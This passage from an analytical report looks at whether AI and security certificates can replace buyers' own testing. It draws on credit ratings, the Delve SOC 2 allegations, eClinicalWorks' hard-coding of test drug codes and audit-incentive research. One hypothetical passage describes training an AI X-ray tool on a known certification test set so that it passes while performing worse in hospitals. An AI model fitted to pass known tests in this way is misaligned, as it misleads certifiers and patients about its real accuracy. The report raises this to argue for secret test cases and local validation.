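EU supervisors could study whether certificates displace banks' own testing at fairly low cost. DORA already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. If the register also recorded which certificates a supplier held and when the bank last tested the service itself, supervisors could compare how recently banks had tested certified and uncertified suppliers of similar services. A bank might audit its largest suppliers more often, and those are also the most likely to be certified, so the comparison should be between suppliers of similar importance to the bank. Following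 the same contract before and after the supplier's first certificate would be better still.

### Credit ratings and the demand that rules create

Credit ratings are the best-documented case in finance of buyers relying on an outside judgement. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a grade from triple-A down. Ratings show what can happen when rules reward buyers for relying on a mark, although they are not certificates and are not evidence about AI.

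In 1936 American regulators used the credit rating agencies' manuals to define which bonds were too speculative for banks to buy. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made the capital that brokers had to hold depend on ratings from agencies it recognised. Many later rules also referred to ratings.

Partnoy (1999) argues in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* that these rules gave the agencies "regulatory licenses" to sell. A borrower would then pay for a good rating even if it gave investors no new information, because the rating allowed banks and insurers to buy the bond or to hold less capital against it. The opposing view is that agencies depend on their reputation, and that investors would come to ignore uninformative ratings.

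The SEC's decision in 2003 to recognise the ratings of DBRS, a Canadian agency, in its rules helps to separate the two explanations. Investors could already read those ratings before the decision. Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found from bond yields that a company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points after the decision if DBRS rated it one notch higher than other agencies did.

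The ratings contained the same information just before and just after recognition, so new information doesn't easily explain the fall. The effect was larger for bonds near the lowest grade that many regulated investors could hold, where a rule-based advantage should matter most, so a general improvement in DBRS's reputation probably doesn't fully explain it either. This is strong evidence that part of a mark's premium can come from the rules that mention it. Software vendors that hold an AI certificate might earn a similar premium if a regulator named that certificate in its rules, even if the certificate's content did not change.

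### When the mark is worth more than the examination

Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model how such rules affect the agency. In their model, rules favouring highly rated bonds increase the number of bonds with high ratings and can make ratings more or less informative. If the rules favour these bonds strongly enough, the agency stops gathering information and gives out high ratings to help investors get around the rules.

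A simplified, invented example shows why. Suppose that 50 of 100 bonds are good and worth 10 more to investors than they cost, and the other 50 are bad and worth 14 less. The average bond is worth 2 less than it costs, so nobody buys without a rating. The agency can examine each bond at a cost of 1, and it collects the investors' whole gain in fees. The rules give the holder of any top-rated bond an extra benefit of B.

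Examine all the bonds and rate only the good ones highly: 50 × (10 + B) − 100 = 400 + 50B

Examine nothing and rate every bond highly (if B is above 2, so that investors buy): 100 × (B − 2) = 100B − 200

With no regulatory benefit, the agency earns 400 by examining the bonds and nothing by rating them all highly, since investors would not buy. Rating them all highly becomes more profitable once the regulatory benefit, B, is above 12. Investors then buy the bonds for that benefit even though they know the rating is meaningless, so better information would not fix the problem.

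The example leaves out the agency's future reputation and any competition, but it suggests a test for proposed rules on AI certificates. Whoever drafts a rule that benefits certified products regardless of how they perform, such as an exemption from local validation, should compare that benefit with the harm a bad product does to its buyer. If the benefit is larger, buyers will want the certificate even from a certifier that examines nothing.

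### What investors examined

Ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from repayments on many home loans, failed badly before the 2008 crisis. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, examined whether investors had done their own analysis of these securities, which should have led them to demand a higher yield on the riskier of two securities with the same rating. They did so for securities rated below triple-A, and yields at issuance helped predict later downgrades and defaults. For triple-A securities, yields at issuance did not predict later performance.

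This fits the idea that the best ratings or certificates replace the most analysis by buyers. However, yields do not directly measure how much investors investigated, and a triple-A investor could have studied the loans and reached the same wrong conclusion as the agency. Investors in lower-rated securities also had more reason to investigate, because they had more to lose from the first defaults. A bank that wants to keep certificates from replacing its own checks might therefore pay most attention to the suppliers it considers lowest-risk, since staff are least likely to feel a need to check those with impressive certificates.

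### After US law removed the references

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, directed federal agencies to replace requirements to rely on credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. From 2013, national banks had to determine for themselves that an issuer could meet its commitments before buying its bonds as investments. They could still consider ratings, but could not rely on them alone. The EU treats certificates very similarly under DORA.

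There is much less evidence on whether investors then did more analysis. The same Act also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits and penalties, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing references to ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings of default after the Act, and that their downgrades became less informative. The agencies seem to have protected themselves without helping investors.

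In 2009 and 2010, state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage-backed securities and hired two asset managers to estimate losses instead. Becker and Opp (2013) found in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* that insurers then had to hold far less capital than under the old system. Rule-makers who remove a certificate from a tender or a regulation should therefore decide what buyers will do in its place, because a bank that replaces a vendor's certificate with a consultant's opinion has still not tested the system.

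### Where the comparison with AI fails

A credit rating predicts one event, default, and anyone can later check whether it happened, so researchers could count Moody's failures. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate predicts no particular outcome, so even a certifier with very poor judgement might never develop a bad record that buyers could find.

A bond also pays the same to every investor, so one careful analysis is useful to all of them. Most of the facts that investors missed by skipping their own analysis in 2006 could have come from a better rating agency. An AI credit model's error rate, however, depends on who applies to each bank, so a bank that skips local tests misses facts that no certifier has.

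Investors can often sell a downgraded bond within days, though at a loss. A bank that loses confidence in a supplier may need months to move its data and retrain its staff, even with the exit plan that DORA requires for critical services. Banks therefore have more reason to examine AI before signing a contract than investors do to examine a bond before buying it.

For now, the largest difference between credit ratings and AI certificates is how financial rules treat them. Ratings determined what banks could buy and how much capital they needed, so a good rating was valuable even when it was wrong. DORA lists certificates among several acceptable kinds of evidence, but doesn't tie purchasing permissions or capital requirements to them. Financial rules therefore create much less demand for AI certificates than they once did for ratings. That could change if supervisors, who are short of AI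 specialists themselves, began to accept a named certificate instead of a bank's own tests.

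## Cases of false certification and the incentives of auditors

A buyer who reads a SOC 2 report carefully still has to trust that an auditor did the tests it describes. In March 2026, former customers of Delve, an American start-up, alleged that Delve itself had written the test results in hundreds of these reports. The allegations concern security audits, not AI certificates, but several of the companies that held the reports sell AI products.

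### How Delve allegedly produced reports

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for audits, mainly for SOC 2 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its marketing mainly promised compliance in days instead of months.

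In a genuine SOC 2 audit, the auditor chooses the tests and writes up the results. DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous former customer of Delve who compared experiences with others, alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote the tests and results itself. By this account, customers accepted ready-made policies, risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that never took place, then added a short description of their company, two diagrams and a signature. DeepDelver says an audit firm then signed the result without checking it.

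DeepDelver's company spent about four hours on the work for the report, plus two hours per employee, so a firm with ten employees would need 24 hours. When the company later tried to do the work properly, it took more than 200 hours. If the account is right, a careless seller could get the report with far less effort than a careful one, which is the reverse of Spence's condition for a useful signal.

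The main evidence is a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public, with links to draft reports. DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were ISO/IEC 27001 forms. One oddly worded sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports, and a sentence with a grammatical mistake appears in 492. These counts cover particular sentences, not whole texts, so they show that the reports came from a common template. Some later accounts, including *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), overstate this finding as 493 nearly identical reports, which would be much more damning.

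The test results are stronger evidence. All 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the auditor could not fully test the same four controls because the relevant event had not happened. According to the reports, no company had suffered a security incident, made a significant change in its key staff or lost a customer during the period. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, it would be about 7%.

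### Delve's replies

Delve denied the allegations within days, in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*. The table sets its answers beside the main accusations.

| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the auditors' conclusions? | Delve, before customers had supplied their details | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports |
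| Why do reports share text? | Delve copied them from one master template | Standard sets of controls and auditors' own templates make overlap normal |
| What are the ready-made minutes and risk assessments? | Fake evidence | Starting points that customers must review and edit |
| Who are the auditors? | Firms run from India that sign whatever Delve sends | Independent, accredited firms that other platforms also use |

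Delve's reply about templates is reasonable for the list of controls, since many companies need the same ones, but it doesn't explain why drafts already contained test results. Delve's best answer is that the leaked files were drafts, so an auditor could still have done the tests and replaced the text. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports from some of the same companies and found the wording identical except for the auditor's signature. This comparison is important, but DeepDelver shows it for only a few companies. An outsider could settle most of the dispute by checking a random sample of final reports against the auditors' working papers.

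In early April Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded a little more, writing in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free re-audits and stopping any automation that touches auditors' work. He admitted poor quality but not fabrication. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the data for a smear campaign, which may be true but would not show that the reports were accurate.

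### Lawsuits and professional action

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, three AI companies that had used Delve, announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. These business decisions are not findings about the reports.

The allegations reached court because of a data breach. In March 2026 hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed that it was one of the victims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. Two people therefore sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve in Texas, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site for compliance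 staff. Mercor was not a Delve customer.

The plaintiffs will have to connect the audits to the breach, which could be difficult. The hackers got in with stolen credentials for publishing LiteLLM. A genuine audit might have led the company to protect those credentials better, but companies with genuine SOC 2 reports also have credentials stolen.

*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports a class action in California on 21 April that names Delve. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* dates a suit over that breach to the same day, and the two are probably the same case. The WeMoral post also says that the AICPA's peer review body, which oversees accountants' checks of other accounting firms, told reviewers to flag identical risk assessments and tests across different clients. WeMoral cites no document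 for this instruction, so it needs confirmation, but it would be a sensible response to the pattern in the leak.

None of these steps is an official finding. Fortune (2026) still described the matter as allegations on 12 May, and Chio wrote on 21 May that the claims were unproven.

### What buyers did with the reports

DeepDelver, whose company used a Delve report in sales, describes sharply different reactions from buyers. "Quite a few" large companies never looked at the report or at the seller's security web page and just ticked a box. Others refused to accept the report as proof, sent questionnaires, and asked for the latest risk assessment and the results of the penetration test, a simulated attack that the seller had never carried out. DeepDelver's company lost several deals during these reviews.

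The buyers who only ticked a box seem to have let the SOC 2 report replace their own checks, but the account doesn't prove it. Without a report, they might have examined just as little and accepted the seller's word. The stricter buyers used the report to complement their own checks, since it gave them specific claims to verify. The account is one anonymous seller's recollection of its own sales, with no count of either group.

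Chio writes that large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve reports in their vendor reviews, and that at least one listed company reportedly cited such a report in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He runs a firm that sells software for checking vendors, so he benefits if buyers lose faith in SOC 2.

A seller can be secure even if its compliance report is worthless. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a statement from a Delve customer to its users, argues that the company's controls exist and work regardless of what happened at Delve. That may well be true, but a buyer who had relied on the report would now need other evidence.

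### What a careful reader could have noticed

A buyer with only one report could not have seen that hundreds of others shared its text, but DeepDelver also found several faults that a reader could have spotted in a single report.

- The report listed cyber insurance as a control, but the auditor's conclusion was that nobody could test it because no security incident had occurred. Anyone can check whether a company has insurance by asking for the policy.
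- The company claimed that the audit covered all five SOC 2 categories, while the list of tests covered only security.
- The description mentioned "the" proxy server and "the" patch management system without naming a product.
- One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another's licence number under the conclusion.

The mismatch over categories matters most for AI, because a buyer who wanted assurance about processing integrity or privacy would have had none. A buyer with the report open could find the mismatch in perhaps ten minutes.

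Price and speed are further clues. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000, then came down to $6,000 with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the audits had cost nothing, that would leave $30 an hour for the testers. Buyers don't normally see what a seller paid for certification, but they can ask. ComplianceHub.Wiki suggests serious scrutiny if a seller got several credentials together for less than $15,000 in under 60 days.

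*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, recommends that buyers also find out whether the auditor is accredited, how many clients it audits each year and whether it has business ties to the platform that prepared the evidence. These checks would catch careless fraud more easily than careful fraud, because a licensed firm with a real office can also sign a report without examining the evidence.

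Buyers could detect copied reports if they pooled them. The operator of a purchasing framework with reports from 50 suppliers could compare the texts by computer in a few minutes. If four reports had the same test results and omitted the same word, the operator could ask why. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so suppliers would have to agree to the pooling when they join the framework.

### eClinicalWorks and a test known in advance

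In the Delve affair, the alleged fault lay with those who were supposed to check. A seller can also deceive a certifier that tests honestly. The clearest example is eClinicalWorks, an American maker of patient-records software. In 2017 it agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims by the US Department of Justice, some of which concerned payments to customers who promoted the product.

The federal government was paying doctors to adopt electronic records, but only if they used certified software, which had to be able to use standard drug codes. According to the Justice Department's announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, the vendor typed the 16 codes used in the certification test into its software instead of programming it to look up any code in a complete database. The software passed without the ability the test was meant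 to measure.

The department also alleged that the software did not reliably check for dangerous combinations of drugs, record orders for scans or log what users did. The company settled without a court deciding whether it was liable. The settlement is still much stronger evidence than the Delve allegations, because investigators with legal powers had examined the company.

A doctor's practice could have caught the alleged trick by entering a seventeenth drug. But most practices had little reason to repeat a government-approved test, and they needed the certificate to get their payments whether or not it was informative. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, one of the company's customers, exposed the problems. He brought the original whistleblower suit and received about $30 million of the settlement.

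The Justice Department later made similar allegations against two other vendors of health records software. Greenway Health settled for $57.25 million in 2019, after the department accused it of modifying the software it used in the test run. NextGen settled for $31 million in 2023 over allegations that it used an auxiliary product to pass certification tests.

AI systems are even easier to fit to a known test. If a certifier checks X-ray tools on the same 500 scans every year, a seller that obtains the scans can add them to its training data. The tool might then find 99% of the tumours in the test but only 80% of those in a hospital, with nothing suspicious in its code. A certifier can guard against this by using new, secret cases for each test. A hospital already has such cases in its past scans, which the seller has never seen, so local testing guards against cheating as well as differences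 between patients.

### How common false certification is

These cases show step by step how a certificate can fail, but not how often certificates fail. Researchers learn of a false report only if someone leaks a file or sues, while ordinary, honest audits attract no coverage. Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers, but no one knows how many SOC 2 reports exist, so no one could calculate the overall rate of false reports even if every allegation were true.

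A random sample of SOC 2 reports could be used to estimate how many are false. If independent accountants repeated the tests behind 200 randomly chosen reports and found that ten were false, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The accountants would need access to sellers' systems and auditors' papers, which the AICPA or a large buyer could negotiate more easily than a university could. Until someone does this, a buyer cannot tell whether Delve is a rare exception or an unusually clumsy example of common practice.

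### Why a seller's auditor may be lenient

Economic theory gives some reason for concern, because the seller normally picks and pays the auditor, and an auditor who fails clients will lose them to a more lenient one. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier may gain by revealing very little, even if it never lies.

Suppose 100 sellers have products worth from £0 to £100 to a buyer, spread evenly. The only certifier can measure quality at no cost. If it publishes each seller's exact quality, it earns the most by charging a fee of £25. The better half of sellers then pay the fee, because buyers offer only £25 for an uncertified product, the average value of the worse half. The certifier earns 50 × £25 = £1,250.

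A certifier can earn more with a certificate that every seller can get. Buyers then offer £50 for a certified product, the average value across the market. If they assume that an uncertified product is worthless, every seller will pay almost £50 for the certificate, and with 100 sellers the certifier earns nearly £5,000. Buyers pay a fair price on average but learn nothing about any one seller. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier screens out products that are worth less than nothing to buyers, so the certificate would show only that a seller meets a minimum standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows something similar, although the standard may have been designed that way for better reasons.

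Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, provided buyers understand what each certificate means. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), sellers choose between strict and lenient certifiers. A seller picks the most lenient one that buyers will still accept, so a seller with a strong reputation can choose an easier examination.

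Suppose that hospitals buy a system only if it is at least two-thirds likely to be good, and that every certifier passes all good systems. If 60% of a famous seller's systems are good, it can use a certifier that passes up to 75% of bad systems, because 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75) is two-thirds. If only 30% of an unknown seller's systems are good, it needs a certifier that passes no more than about 21% of bad ones. A strict certificate may therefore be a sign that the seller needed one to persuade buyers, and a large company's certificate may involve less scrutiny than a start-up's.

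Buyers in this model know how strict each certifier is, but the companies that accepted a Delve report as a checklist item apparently did not ask who had signed it. If most buyers don't ask, an unknown seller can choose the most lenient auditor too, and careful auditors lose business because their work takes longer and costs more.

Auditors who care about their reputation have a reason not to sign false reports. A large accounting firm that signed one could lose clients worth far more than the fee. This deterrent is weaker for a small firm with little reputation to lose, and it works only if someone eventually discovers the false report.

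Data from other markets suggest that the pressure is real. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million American vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. This is evidence against simply encouraging more firms to offer AI certification, at least where customers want a pass rather than an accurate assessment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did, and fewer when the same auditor had visited before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, so the first comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of payment.

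### The Gujarat experiment

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers the best evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. Factories there had to choose and pay an auditor to check their pollution each year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

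The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the factories in the treatment group and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so an auditor could not win business by being lenient. Engineers from independent colleges then visited a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

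Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Like the repeated sentences in the Delve files, this pattern was visible only when reports were compared.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly about those in the treatment group, so differences in competence or character cannot explain the result. Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, presumably because owners expected the regulator to see the true figures.

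The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so it doesn't show which had the most effect. The fixed fee was also higher than many auditors had been charging, which gave them the money to audit properly.

Pollution is easier to audit than an AI company. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings, although the smoke may have changed in the meantime. An auditor who rechecks a management system has to judge whether a risk assessment was thorough, and two honest auditors may disagree. Lessons from pollution audits therefore apply best to measurable properties, such as whether backups took place or how many tumours a tool finds in a new set of scans.

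### Remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest

Under the main AI certification schemes, suppliers choose their own auditors. The operator of a purchasing framework could instead copy the Gujarat design. Each supplier would pay a fixed fee into a pool, the operator would randomly assign an auditor with the right expertise, and a second firm would repeat some of the tests. Buyers would then know that no supplier had picked an auditor for being lenient.

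A global software company would reasonably refuse a separate audit for every framework, so a professional or accreditation body might be better placed to run the scheme. Audit firms that have spent years building a client base would oppose the scheme. A less ambitious version would let sellers choose their auditors but add random rechecks. The evidence for this version is weaker because the Gujarat experiment did not test rechecks alone.

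Simple arithmetic shows how many rechecks such a scheme needs. Suppose an auditor saves $10,000 of work by signing a report without doing the tests. If the chance of a recheck that exposes this is p and the penalty is F, cheating pays when:

10,000 > p × F

If an auditor gains $10,000 by cheating, the penalty must exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable when the chance of exposure is 20%, and $1 million when it is 1%. Losing its licence might cost a large accounting firm that much, but a small one could close and reopen under another name. DeepDelver alleges that Delve moved to another audit firm once customers began to question the first. The body that runs rechecks would therefore have to check small firms often, or exclude the individuals who signed off as well as the firm.
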